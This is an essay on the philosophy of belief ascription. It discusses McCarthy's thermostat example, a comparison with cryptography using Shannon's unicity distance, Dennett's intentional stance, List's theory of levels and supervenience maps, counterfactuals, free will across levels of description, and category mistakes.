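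A rival scheme ascribes one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. The table compares the two schemes in four situations.

| Dial | Room | Three-belief scheme | Two-temperature scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 17° | "The room is too cold" | "It is 17°", "It should be 20°" |
| 23° | 20° | "The room is too cold" | "It is 20°", "It should be 23°" |
| 20° | 20° | "The room is OK" | "It is 20°", "It should be 20°" |
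| 20° | 23° | "The room is too hot" | "It is 23°", "It should be 20°" |

The two schemes have no sentence in common. If both are good and we apply McCarthy's rule to them as they stand, the thermostat believes nothing. The criterion about obvious consequences prevents this. If the room is at 17 degrees and should be at 20, it obviously follows that the room is too cold, as long as we count a gap of a degree or more as too cold. With such consequences added, the rival scheme contains every belief in the simple one, so those are the beliefs the two share. In the first situation, the thermostat therefore believes that the room is too cold but does not believe that it is at 17 degrees.

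Whether the economy criterion also favours the simple scheme depends on what we count as the machine. By this criterion, we prefer B1 to B2 if B2 contains all the beliefs in B1 and some others, and B1 accounts for all the state changes and outputs that B2 does. Both schemes account for the same messages to the furnace, but they may not account for the same state changes. Suppose the machine is only a switch with three positions, and the dial and thermometer are outside it and provide its inputs. Three beliefs then cover every change, so we prefer the simple scheme. But if the machine is the whole unit on the wall, it changes state between the first situation and the second, because someone has turned the dial and the thermometer has risen. The simple scheme has no change of belief to match this, while the rival has two, so we can't prefer the simple scheme on grounds of economy.

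In 1979 McCarthy thought it unclear which scheme was better, though anyone concerned with errors in the thermometer would want to ascribe beliefs about the temperature. If the thermometer sticks at 17 in a warm room, we can then say that the thermostat has a false belief about the temperature. With the simple scheme, we can say only that it wrongly believes the room is too cold, which might equally be due to a faulty dial. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy wrote that one can properly consider a thermostat to have just three possible beliefs.

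If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, the thermostat's beliefs no longer produce heat. McCarthy still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, since this may help whoever mends it. He justified this by saying that our language distinguishes a broken temperature control system from a certain collection of parts. A broken control system has a goal that it is failing to achieve. If we describe the same object as a metal strip, a dial and two loose wires, it has no goal, and we can explain everything it does without mentioning beliefs. Since M is one of the arguments of β, describing M differently can change which schemes are good.

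McCarthy took a more practical example from his own heating system. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck, and no part of the system detected the failure. Anyone who ascribed a single false belief to "the heating" would have looked for a faulty thermostat.

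Some philosophers would not ascribe beliefs to thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposed a "unity condition", under which intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify otherwise disparate episodes. A person who thinks a room is too cold may put on a jumper, shut a window or complain, and we need the belief to see what these actions have in common. A thermostat does the same thing every time, and we can explain it by a bent strip of metal. McCarthy's answer for thermostats as a class was that the beliefs stay the same across designs while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary. So whether the ascription unifies anything also depends on whether we are describing one thermostat or many.

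### The argument from cryptography

Under McCarthy's rule, a system has few beliefs if very different schemes are acceptable for it. McCarthy thought this unlikely for systems of practical interest, and compared ascribing beliefs with solving a cryptogram. The solver guesses the kind of cipher and parts of the text, and stops on finding a cipher that would produce the cryptogram from a plausible message. The solver never proves the solution is the only one, but people almost never find two solutions except for very short cryptograms. Here β is the general idea of encipherment and B is the particular cipher. McCarthy added that if radically different schemes were equally good, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we say about our acquaintances.

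In his 1986 letter to Dennett, McCarthy was more confident. He wrote that artifacts with two interpretations in terms of beliefs and goals are rare and arise only where the problem has some symmetry, though sometimes a minor detail also remains open. He expected any reasonably elaborate robot to have only one interpretation. Objects that neither a designer nor natural selection has produced almost always have no interpretation worth mentioning.

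In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out how long a cryptogram must be to have one solution. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for one particular letter, so there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. A wrong key nearly always produces gibberish because English is *redundant*, meaning that most strings of letters are not English. Let H be the base-10 logarithm of the number of keys and D the redundancy per letter. About one in 10^(DN) strings of N letters makes sense, so about 10^(H − DN) wrong keys should produce a sensible message. This number falls to one when N = H/D, a length Shannon called the *unicity distance*.

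Shannon put H at about 20 and D at about 0.7, which gave about 30 letters. The value of H was a slip. Diffie (2015) noted in *Preface to Claude Shannon’s A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* that the logarithm is about 27, which raises the result to 38 letters. But short messages do not contain every letter of the alphabet, so they use only part of the key. Shannon allowed for this later in the paper and got about 27 letters, and he reported an experimental range of 20 to 30. A common later estimate puts the redundancy of English higher, at 3.2 bits per letter. Dividing the 88.4 bits for 26! keys by 3.2 gives 27.6 letters. A figure near 28 is therefore sound, although the calculations behind it rest on different assumptions.

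McCarthy's letter included two cryptogram puzzles, each with a second solution for Dennett to find. One was the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing). The letter m occurs only once and f does not occur at all, so the same cryptogram could also conceal *fort* (strong) in place of *mort*. The sentence has 30 letters, slightly more than the unicity distance for English, but that distance is only a guide to the typical message. The two solutions differ in only one letter, but the difference in meaning would matter to anyone who cared about the prisoner. Similarly, two schemes of belief might agree on nearly everything a government believes and differ only on whether it expects the treaty to hold.

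It is hard to say how far the comparison with ciphers supports McCarthy. A cryptographer can count the keys and has statistics for English, but nobody knows how many schemes of belief are possible, or how often one would look sensible by chance. We therefore can't calculate how long we must watch a person before only one scheme fits. The criteria still help. The economy criterion rules out schemes as complicated as the behaviour they explain, much as a short key limits a cipher, and the criteria of consistency and rationality resemble the redundancy of English. A person observed for years is like a very long cryptogram, and a thermostat is like a very short one. Shannon warned that a solution is highly suspicious if the text is no longer than the unicity distance, since the analyst may have read it into the material.

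A cryptogram also normally has an author who wrote one particular message. A program that stores sentences and reasons from them has a comparable text in its stored sentences, and McCarthy admitted that he would be somewhat embarrassed if an entirely different set met his criteria equally well. A dog has no such text, so if two schemes both fit the dog, there is nothing further to check them against.

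### Symmetry and indeterminacy

The philosopher W. V. Quine held that rival interpretations are always available. In his example from 1960, a linguist hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and translates it as "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" fits the same occasions, because a rabbit is present exactly when undetached parts of one are. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but a rival translator can compensate by translating the word for "same" differently. Davidson extended the problem to belief, since an interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, indeterminacy implies that there can never be a single correct way of determining what people mean or what they believe.

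Shannon's calculation does not refute this, because it assumes that wrong keys give random results, whereas Quine designed his alternative so that each change compensates for another. Some ciphers have this property too. In an artificial language whose letters are all equally common and independent of one another, a simple substitution turns any message into an equally probable one, and Shannon showed that no amount of text then gives a unique solution. McCarthy's claim that symmetry is rare therefore matters more to his argument than the number 28.

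One of McCarthy's own examples has such a symmetry. He quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that if the owner puts the control on a radiator, the control will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. He approved of the wording and thought the makers could have left off the quotation marks. But we could also say that the control correctly believes the air around it is hot, and that its goal is to turn the blanket down whenever that air is hot. Both schemes use the same number of beliefs and account for the same outputs and state changes. The control is mistaken only under the first scheme, and further observation would not help us choose between them.

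The maker meant the blanket to keep the sleeper comfortable in a room, which favours the first scheme, but the seven criteria do not include makers' intentions. Commenting on Dennett's work, McCarthy (1979) suggested that ascribing beliefs may be one way of explaining a thing by its design. On that view, the maker's purpose could count as evidence. McCarthy could also reply that the symmetry disappears in more elaborate machines. If a robot noticed the radiator and went to measure the temperature by the far wall, it would be behaving as though it cared about the room, and the scheme about nearby air would no longer explain what it did.

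Davidson thought this kind of indeterminacy was harmless. He compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, which gives different numbers for the same facts. His comparison fits the two accounts of the blanket well, because they agree about everything the control does and about how hot the room is. The comparison is less reassuring if rival schemes can lead us to expect different behaviour, as Dennett thought they could.

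### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, we use its physical structure. In the *design stance*, we use its purpose, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains gears or integrated circuits. In the *intentional stance*, we ascribe beliefs and goals to the system and predict that it will do what it believes will achieve its goals. A chess player facing a computer usually has to adopt the intentional stance, because the program is too complicated to predict in the other ways.

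McCarthy agreed with much of this but was more cautious about ascribing specific beliefs. He thought the chess programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost no general beliefs about chess. None could represent the thought that Black has a backward pawn and that White may be able to cramp Black's position by attacking it. He also distinguished using a law of logic from believing it. A program that infers q from p and "if p then q" uses the rule, but to believe it, the program would need a language in which it could form sentences about sentences. So someone who predicts a program's moves successfully may still be ascribing too much to it.

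Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what belief is. For a realist, whether someone has a certain belief is like whether he has a certain virus, an objective internal matter about which observers can make good guesses. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether he has style or talent. Dennett wanted a position between these two, and in *Real Patterns* (1991) he explained it using pictures made of black and white dots. A picture contains a real pattern if some description of the picture is shorter than a list of all its dots. If the dots form stripes but one in ten is the wrong colour, "stripes, with these exceptions" may be shorter than the full list. A second observer might see a simpler pattern in the same dots and accept more exceptions, and both patterns would be real.

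Dennett held that two schemes may ascribe substantially different beliefs to the same person, and even yield different predictions, without any deeper fact to show that one of them gives the person's real beliefs. He did not infer from this that belief is an illusion. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which he regarded as abstract objects definable in terms of physical forces and other properties.

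Dennett's two patterns each tolerate errors, while McCarthy's argument assumes that a correct solution fits almost perfectly. With D at 0.7 and no errors allowed, Shannon's formula gives 38 letters as the length needed before we can expect a unique solution. By a rough extension of his calculation, we need about 64 letters if we accept solutions with up to one wrong letter in ten, because many more strings are then close enough to English. Once we accept slightly more than three wrong letters in ten, nearly every string is close enough to some sensible message, and no cryptogram is long enough to give a unique solution. So McCarthy's argument is strong when a scheme fits closely, but it weakens as the best available scheme makes more errors. Schemes for governments probably make many, since a description by beliefs and goals leaves out so much of what governments do.

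### When more than one scheme is good

Suppose that two good schemes for a government differ on whether it believes the treaty will hold. McCarthy's rule still gives the sentence "the government believes the treaty will hold" definite truth conditions, and the sentence is false because only one of the good schemes ascribes that belief. If the other scheme ascribes the belief that the treaty will fail, the government does not have that belief either, so the disagreement leaves it with fewer beliefs.

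Ascribing only the beliefs that all good schemes share may leave out too many, because the shared beliefs need not themselves form a good scheme. Suppose a woman leaves home with an umbrella. In one scheme, she expects rain and wants to stay dry, and in another she expects fierce sun and wants shade. Both schemes satisfy the criterion of rationality, but they share at most the belief that there will be either rain or fierce sun. Without a shared goal, that belief does not explain why she took the umbrella, so the common part fails the criterion.

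We could change the rule so that an ascription is true if every good scheme includes it, false if none does, and neither if some do and others don't. The sentence about the treaty would then have no truth value, even at the level where we ascribe beliefs to governments. Relative meaning requires that the sentence have a definite sense at that level, so the sentence would not be relatively meaningful.

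The blanket example suggests a different treatment. "The control is mistaken" is true in the scheme about the room and false in the scheme about the nearby air, so we could say that it is true or false only relative to such a scheme. This resembles relative meaning, but the sentence is relative to a scheme rather than a level, since both schemes describe the control in equally fine terms. If a level often has more than one good scheme, specifying only the level is often not enough to give an ascription a definite sense.

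The second-order definition also raises a doubt about whether plain ascriptions of belief are relatively meaningful. We can describe W and M in as much detail as we like. If someone stated the seven criteria in terms of voltages, McCarthy's rule would define belief in those terms, and "the thermostat believes the room is too cold" would have truth conditions at the level of circuits. The criteria are hard to state this way because they use words such as "obvious", "plausible", "observation" and "assertion". A circuit engineer can measure the voltage on an input line, but to call it an observation of the room rather than of the air near a radiator, he must already have chosen between schemes of belief.

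## What survives translation from one level to another

If the voltages in a thermostat determine what it believes, then some set of voltages corresponds to the belief that the room is too cold, even if no engineer could describe that set. To judge how much this proves, we need a theory of levels that separates the facts at a level from the words available for stating them, such as the one the philosopher Christian List proposed in *Levels* (2019).

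### A language and a set of states for each level

In List's framework, a level of description is a language together with a set of possible states, which he calls worlds. Each state specifies whether each sentence of the language is true or false, and nothing more. A *supervenience map* takes every lower-level state to the upper-level state that it determines, which makes the map *total*. Every upper-level state has at least one lower-level state that determines it, and may have many.

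Suppose a cabinet has three ministers, and the lower-level language can express only which of them expect a treaty to hold. There are then eight lower-level states. The upper-level language has only the sentence "the government believes the treaty will hold" and its negation, so there are two upper-level states. If we stipulate that a government believes what most of its cabinet believes, four lower-level states map to each upper-level state. Someone who thinks in terms of ministers will find an upper-level state incomplete, because it does not specify which ministers hold the belief. List stresses that it nevertheless contains all the facts at its own level.

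List's levels need not form a single sequence. Biological and geological facts may both supervene on physical facts, though neither supervenes on the other. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008), started from observables instead of languages. An observable is a variable with a stated meaning and range of values, and a level of abstraction is a finite set of observables. A wine taster's observables might include colour and acidity, while a buyer's might include vintage and price. Floridi wanted people to specify their level of abstraction before making claims about a system. The taster's observables do not determine the price, so there is no map from the taster's level to the buyer's. A sentence about the price therefore has no truth conditions in terms of taste. List's maps exist only where the lower level determines the upper one, and in those cases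 it is much harder to argue that a sentence is relatively meaningful.

### The translation objection

Given a total map, a defender of supervenience would offer a list of lower-level states as the translation of any upper-level sentence. The list contains every state that the map takes to an upper-level state where the sentence is true, and is called the *inverse image* of the sentence's upper-level truth conditions. In the cabinet example, the inverse image of "the government believes the treaty will hold" is the set of four states in which at least two members expect it to. The sentence therefore has truth conditions at the level of ministers, so it is not relatively meaningful in the strict sense. The same argument applies to every other upper-level sentence.

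The lower-level language may have no words for the set. In *Extending List's Levels*, Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019) gave an example of this, which we can picture as an endless row of lamps. The lower-level language has a sentence for each lamp ("lamp 1 is on", "lamp 2 is on" and so on) and can combine only finitely many of them. The upper-level language has only the sentence F, which is true when every lamp is on. F picks out exactly one lower-level state, but no lower-level sentence picks out that state, because each mentions only finitely many lamps and leaves open whether the others are on. But this doesn't make F meaningless as a claim about lamps.

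List argued that this lack of words is normal. A language has at most as many sentences as there are whole numbers, but an infinite set of states has more subsets than that. Nearly all sets of lower-level states therefore have no lower-level sentence that describes them, and he thought it would be a "cosmic coincidence" if the sets that matter to the special sciences all did. This counting argument is less decisive than it looks, because the upper-level language has no more sentences than the lower-level one can have. The sets that chemists or historians talk about could still all be among those that lower-level sentences describe.

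Dewar and colleagues identified conditions under which every upper-level sentence has a lower-level translation. Both languages must be first-order, which means roughly that they can describe objects and generalise about them. The two levels must agree wherever their vocabularies overlap, and there must be a joint theory that is true in exactly the possible combinations of lower-level and upper-level states. The result then follows from a theorem of the logician Evert Beth. The theorem doesn't apply to the lamps, because any set of sentences that permits all the right combinations also permits the one in which every lamp is on and F is false. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that the existence of such a joint theory is a fairly strong assumption. For a government, the theory would have to allow every possible combination of officials' opinions and government beliefs and rule out all the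 others.

But the objection concerns sets of states, so it holds even if we have no words for those sets. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom List quotes, accepted that if everything is physical, some physical predicate must be true of all monetary exchanges and nothing else. He added that only listing the cases could convince us we had found it. Anyone who thinks that ascriptions are relatively meaningful must therefore find fault with the map, or find sentences that it does not translate properly.

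### States with no upper-level counterpart

Dewar and colleagues questioned whether the map has to cover every lower-level state. Supervenience requires only that there be no upper-level difference without a lower-level difference, so some lower-level states may determine nothing of interest at the upper level. They would not expect a quantum vacuum to determine any but trivial chemical facts, or the chemistry of Venus's atmosphere to determine any biological facts.

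McCarthy's account already allows for such states, since his predicate atp marks where an approximate theory applies. In his 1980 notes, he added that a theory may imply that it will stop applying after some time, or that some of its objects will disappear. An example would be a theory of a provisional government that must dissolve itself after an election.

With a partial map, some lower-level states correspond to no upper-level state, so the upper-level sentence is neither true nor false in them. We could count it as false there. This seems right for Venus, where "some organism is hungry" is false. It seems less natural in the middle of a coup, when "the government believes the treaty will hold" and "the government does not believe it" may be equally out of place. Either way, the sentence about the government keeps its lower-level truth conditions wherever there is a government, and people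 would rarely use it anywhere else. A partial map therefore narrows the translation objection but does not answer it.

### More than one map

List allows at most one supervenience map from one level to another, because he takes the lower level to determine the upper. But in the cabinet example, we got a map only by stipulating that the majority decides. Someone else might count the prime minister's opinion as the government's, or require unanimity. We ascribe the belief to the government in four of the eight states under the majority rule, in a different set of four under the prime minister rule, and in only one under the unanimity rule. The three rules give the same result in only four states. If only the prime minister expects the treaty to hold, for example, we ascribe the belief to the government under the prime minister rule but not under the other two.

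Each rule is a total map and gives the sentence definite truth conditions at the level of ministers. The ministers' opinions do not determine which rule to use, but further facts might. If the constitution requires the cabinet to vote and everyone then acts on the result, we have good reason to prefer the majority rule. Without such facts, the translation objection proves only that the sentence has truth conditions relative to each map.

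A diplomat's theory offers a better prospect for relative meaning. It may predict much of what a government will do if it believes that a treaty will hold, but include no rule for working out that belief from ministers' opinions. The sentence "the government believes that the treaty will hold" then has a definite role in the theory, while several sets of ministers' states could equally well be its translation. A critic could call this ordinary ambiguity, with one sense of "the government believes" for each map from ministers' states to the government's beliefs. List's framework fits the critic's description, since three maps would need three separate upper levels.

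### A counterfactual in five states

Counterfactuals raise a difficulty even when there is only one map. Suppose a tank receives 3 litres of water a minute from a spring. A large tap adds 2 litres a minute and a small tap adds 1. Let x be 1 if the large tap is open and 0 if it is shut, define y in the same way for the small tap, and let u be the total flow. The upper-level theory is u = 3 + 2x + y. The lower-level description distinguishes five states.

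| Lower-level state | x | y | Actual u | 3 + 2x + y | Does the upper theory apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | Yes |

Suppose the actual state is 1, with both taps shut, and someone says, "If x were 1, u would be 5." In the upper theory, we open the large tap, leave the small one shut and get 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, so the sentence is true. At the lower level, the large tap is open in states 3, 4 and 5. Even if we also require the small tap to stay shut, as in the upper theory, both state 3, where the flow is 5, and state 4, where it is 2, remain possible. Nothing in the table gives us a reason to choose one over the other.

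Translating the counterfactual still gives us a definite set of lower-level states. In the upper theory, the counterfactual is true whenever the small tap is shut, so its inverse image consists of states 1 and 3. But we found that set by evaluating the sentence in the upper theory and carrying the result down. Someone who tried to evaluate the same words using only the five lower-level states would have no reason to include state 1.

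We could tell this person to ignore state 4 because the upper theory doesn't apply there, much as the ski instructors ignore odd ways of bending the knees. This gives the answer we want, but it uses the upper theory to decide which lower-level states matter.

### Closeness between states

David Lewis's account of counterfactuals promises an answer that does not depend on the upper theory. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), he ranked possible worlds by their overall similarity to the actual one. "If A were true, C would be true" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. (It is also true, trivially, if A is impossible.)

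Suppose we treat the five states as the possible worlds and measure closeness by the positions of the taps. States 3 and 4 are then equally close to state 1, since each differs from it only in the large tap. Lewis's rule therefore makes both "if x were 1, u would be 5" and "if x were 1, u would be 2" false, though "if x were 1, u would be either 5 or 2" is true. On Stalnaker's account, the first two sentences are neither true nor false.

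Lewis's rule gives the counterfactual truth conditions at the lower level, but not the ones we carried down from the upper theory. Under his rule, it is true only in state 3, because he counts every world as closest to itself. The two sets of truth conditions give different results for state 1, the actual state.

A finer measure of similarity can break the tie in either direction. If we also count similarity in the flow, state 4 is closer, because 2 is nearer to 3 than 5 is. The philosopher Kit Fine raised a problem of this kind in 1975. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he pressed it and the mechanism failed would be far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 that approximate similarity of outcome counts for little or nothing. He gave the most weight to avoiding large breaches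 of natural law and to matching actual history exactly over as large a region as possible.

Suppose we look more closely at the tank and find that a rock blocks the spring only in state 4. Let z be 1 if the rock is there and 0 otherwise. The finer formula u = 3 + 2x + y − 3z fits all five states. If we opened the large tap and left the small tap and the spring as they are, we would move from state 1 to state 3, and the flow would be 5. The finer description therefore gives the same answer as the upper theory, and a plumber could explain why without using that theory.

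An opponent could still describe the five states differently. Let w be 1 if either the large tap is open or the rock is there, but not both, and 0 otherwise. Together with x and y, w distinguishes the states just as well as z does. But w is 0 in states 1 and 4 and 1 in state 3, so if we start in state 1 and open the large tap while holding w fixed, we get state 4, with a flow of 2. I think z is the better choice because a plumber can remove the rock without touching a tap, while nobody can change w except by moving the tap or the rock.

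We can thus use similarity to find an answer for the tank again, because the finer description has parts that we can change separately. The counterfactual about the tap is then not relatively meaningful. "If the cabinet had expected a breach, the government would have left the treaty" is harder to assess, because nobody can change a cabinet's expectation and leave everything else as it was. Two people who agree on every fact about the officials may therefore rank the alternatives differently.

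### Open options above a deterministic level

The claim that a government *could* have left a treaty is about which options it had. McCarthy remarked in his 1980 notes that some points of view would include causes and wishes but lack determinism. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011, published in *Noûs* in 2014), List worked out how this can happen even if physics is deterministic.

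A history is a sequence of states over time. A level is deterministic if any two possible histories that match up to some moment also match from then on. List calls an action possible for an agent at a given moment if the agent performs it in some possible history that matches the actual one up to that moment, when both are described in terms of agents and their surroundings.

Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, illustrates the idea with a desire for water. Suppose two physical states, a and b, each amount to the same desire in the same office. The laws of physics lead from a to the person getting up for a glass of water, and from b to the person finishing a paragraph first. Neither physical history branches. But a description in terms of desires and intentions does not distinguish a from b, so at that level two histories begin the same way and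 then diverge, and both actions are possible for the agent.

List suggested that asking whether a system is deterministic may not be meaningful without specifying a level. This is close to relative meaning but not the strict kind, because in the example "the system is deterministic" has a truth value at both levels, true at the physical level and false at the psychological level.

An opponent may suspect that the branching only reflects our ignorance of whether the person was in state a or state b. List answered that our best theories of agency, which build on decision theory, ascribe several options to people. Adding or removing an option that nobody chooses can change what such a theory predicts. He took this as a reason to regard the options as real, and *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* presents this as an indispensability argument. He accepted that a deterministic psychology would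 refute him. A complete translation of psychology into physics would not necessarily do so, because the psychological histories could still branch.

List's notion of ability is stricter than McCarthy's. He gives the example of a pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. McCarthy's test replaces an automaton's outputs, so we could feed the right commands to the pianist's hands and conclude that the pianist can play the sonata. List required that playing well be possible in the agent's actual psychological state and surroundings, so a general disposition to play well was not enough. But if that state leaves several actions open, the choice between them may look like a fluke. List replied that an action can be possible without being rational for the agent or endorsed by the agent. For example, Martin Luther could have withdrawn his criticism of the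 Church, but only by betraying his own beliefs.

Critics have focused on what the definition holds fixed. Birch (2020, *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*) pointed out that it lets only the psychological past restrict what an agent can do, and so presupposes that free will is compatible with determinism. He paired each physical history with a psychological one and proposed that a pair is open to an agent only if its physical history also matches the actual physical past. If the laws are deterministic and nobody can change them or the supervenience map, that past leaves only one action open. Birch acknowledged that one can avoid this conclusion by rejecting his proposal, but he expected many people who believe in free will to accept that nobody can do what is physically impossible.

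List had objected that such arguments make a category mistake by moving between physics and agency. Birch replied that List himself has to mention both levels to state that one supervenes on the other. Everyday sentences also mix levels, as when someone says he can try to stop a virus spreading but cannot stop it mutating. If mixed sentences are acceptable, "the government believed" does not lose its meaning merely because the rest of the sentence is about a minister.

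In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2020) put the dispute in terms of probabilities. His example has three possible physical states at each of three times, and each state leads to exactly one later state. If the initial states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, an agent in a certain psychological state at the second time moves to one state with probability 0.375 and to another with probability 0.625. Gebharter argued that spreading the probability over several initial states makes sense only if we want to explain why an agent can *feel* free. If we give the actual initial state a probability of 1, every later probability becomes 0 or 1, so the agent has only one possible next state.

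Menges imagined Afia, who wants water and gets up to fetch it. Afterwards we work out that her desire must have been state a. It then seems natural to say that there was nothing she could have done to stay in her chair. Menges drew the milder conclusion that determinism rules out doing otherwise in one everyday sense of "can", but accepted that Afia could have done otherwise in List's sense.

The critics hold the actual physical state fixed, while List holds only the psychological state fixed. They can agree about every fact at both levels and still disagree about what Afia could have done, just as two people could agree about the five states of the tank and disagree about the flow. The sentence "Afia could have stayed in her chair" also has an inverse image, which contains every physical history that matches a history in which she stays, psychologically and up to that moment. It includes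 the history through state a, in which the laws of physics take her out of the chair. Someone working only with physical possibility would leave that history out.

List thought "could" still has a meaning when we turn to physics. He followed the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who treats "can" as short for "can, in view of certain facts", where the context supplies the facts. Brutus could have spared Caesar given his capacities as an agent, but if determinism is true, he could not have done so given everything that had happened physically before the murder. On this analysis, the sentence has a definite sense once we specify which facts to hold fixed. List thought questions of responsibility concern the agent's capacities.

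### Physics without a starting configuration

Even where upper-level facts have lower-level truth conditions, upper-level *laws* may not follow from lower-level ones. McCarthy's robots in the Game of Life are an example. Their physics is the rule that a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on and otherwise turns off. McCarthy pointed out that the psychological laws the robots obey can't be derived from this rule without some information about the starting configuration.

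Designers could build robots in the Life world in infinitely many ways. According to what McCarthy called a folk theorem, any other cellular automaton can be built within Life by using sufficiently large squares of Life cells as its cells. One population of robots might be made directly of Life patterns, while another lived in a different automaton, with its own rule, built from Life cells. The two populations could have different psychologies, or the same psychology in quite different patterns. If a psychological law holds after one starting configuration and fails after another, it cannot follow from Life's rule alone.

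This does not refute the translation objection. If a total map exists, the sentence "some robot believes that its neighbour is hostile" still has an inverse image, the set of all grids in which some robot has that belief. But the set would include grids containing robots of infinitely many designs, and a robot that knew only the rule would not know whether the actual grid was in the set.

A robot that also knew the starting configuration might derive the psychological laws from that configuration and the rule. McCarthy listed other ways a robot could learn them. Its designers could build the knowledge in, or it could generalise from experience and pass the results on through an educational system. It could also discover through experimental biology how robots are made of cells. He thought humans are in a similar position. The accepted laws of physics allow only one chemistry, but physics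 and chemistry together allow many biologies. He held that basic neurophysiology likewise allows an arbitrary mental structure, because neurons are universal computing elements. To find out what mental structure people actually have, we must therefore do psychological experiments, or determine the anatomy of the brain and the information stored in it.

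## Whether a distinct notion of meaning is needed

If a total map gives every upper-level sentence some lower-level truth conditions, then a sentence that seems to lose its meaning at the lower level may really have a different fault. Philosophers had described several such faults before McCarthy wrote about approximate theories, and a stranger sentence than the one about the treaty makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose Anna sees dark clouds and expects rain. A scientist who is recording from one cell in her brain says, "This neuron believes it will rain." (Whether her whole brain believes it is a separate dispute.)

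Four related sentences help to test a diagnosis:

- Negation: "This neuron does not believe it will rain."
- "If": "If neurons have beliefs, this one believes it will rain."
- "Or": "Either this neuron believes it will rain or it is firing."
- Two levels: "Anna believes it will rain because this neuron is firing."

The negation and the sentence with "or" both sound about as odd as the original. The sentence with "if" may be wrong but is not odd in the same way, and the one about Anna is crude neuroscience that anyone can follow. These judgements are informal and follow the pattern that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives for sentences like "the number two is green". The philosopher Ofra Magidor, who wrote that entry, defends one of the diagnoses.

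### A category mistake

Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake" and illustrated it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) with a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The University is the way these are organised, not a further building. Someone who looks for Anna's belief in one of her neurons might be making a similar mistake.

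The usual view in the 1940s and 1950s was that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. Assuming that a sentence with a meaningless part is itself meaningless, the negation of a category mistake is meaningless too, and so are the sentences with "if" and "or". The sentence about Anna is meaningful, because it applies "believes" to a person and "is firing" to a cell. This view is wrong about the sentence with "if".

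In *Category Mistakes* (2013), Magidor argued that such sentences are meaningful, and most of her arguments also apply to the sentence about the neuron. "The thing on the screen believes it will rain" is odd if the screen shows a neuron, but not if it shows Anna. The words mean the same in both cases, so the sentence is meaningful in both. "Anna dreamt that a neuron believed it would rain" could be true, which is hard to explain if its last six words mean nothing. The sentence about the neuron also has correct and incorrect French translations. If "believes it will rain" stands for a function that gives each object a truth value, the rule that gives the sentence about Anna a meaning also gives one to the sentence about the neuron.

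Someone who holds that these sentences are meaningless can answer the last argument. The meaning of a sentence may depend on the meanings of its parts even if some grammatical combinations of parts have no meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. But they still need a rule that excludes only the meaningless combinations. The argument about the screen is harder to answer. They could say instead that the sentence has a meaning but expresses no content when the screen shows a neuron, perhaps because nothing in the context determines what "believes" stands for. But in "Anna believes it will rain. So does this neuron", the second sentence takes its content from the first and is still odd.

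Magidor also argued from metaphor. A critic may call a poem pregnant, and Magidor held that any plausible theory of metaphor requires those words to have a literal meaning too. This matters here because the scientist may have been speaking figuratively. Malik replied in *Metaphorical Utterances and Category Mistakes* (2018) that Magidor's arguments from metaphor assume a close relationship between metaphors and category mistakes. Her case doesn't need those arguments, since the ones about the screen and the dream do not involve metaphor.

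### A sentence with no truth value

In *On Referring* (1950), P. F. Strawson discussed the sentence "The king of France is wise". Since France has no king, he held that someone who says this today says nothing true or false. We now say that the sentence *presupposes* that there is a king, meaning that speakers are expected to take it for granted. "Believes it will rain" might similarly presuppose that its subject has beliefs. (Strawson did not extend his diagnosis in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes*, he was among those who treated category mistakes as meaningless in the 1950s.)

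A sentence and its negation usually share their presuppositions. "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that neurons could have beliefs" is a natural reply to the scientist, and equally natural if she says that the neuron does not believe it will rain. In the sentence with "if", the first half supplies what the second presupposes, so no presupposition fails. In the sentence with "or", the first half presupposes that the neuron has beliefs, and the second does not cancel this presupposition. The sentence about Anna presupposes only that Anna has beliefs. This diagnosis therefore fits all four judgements.

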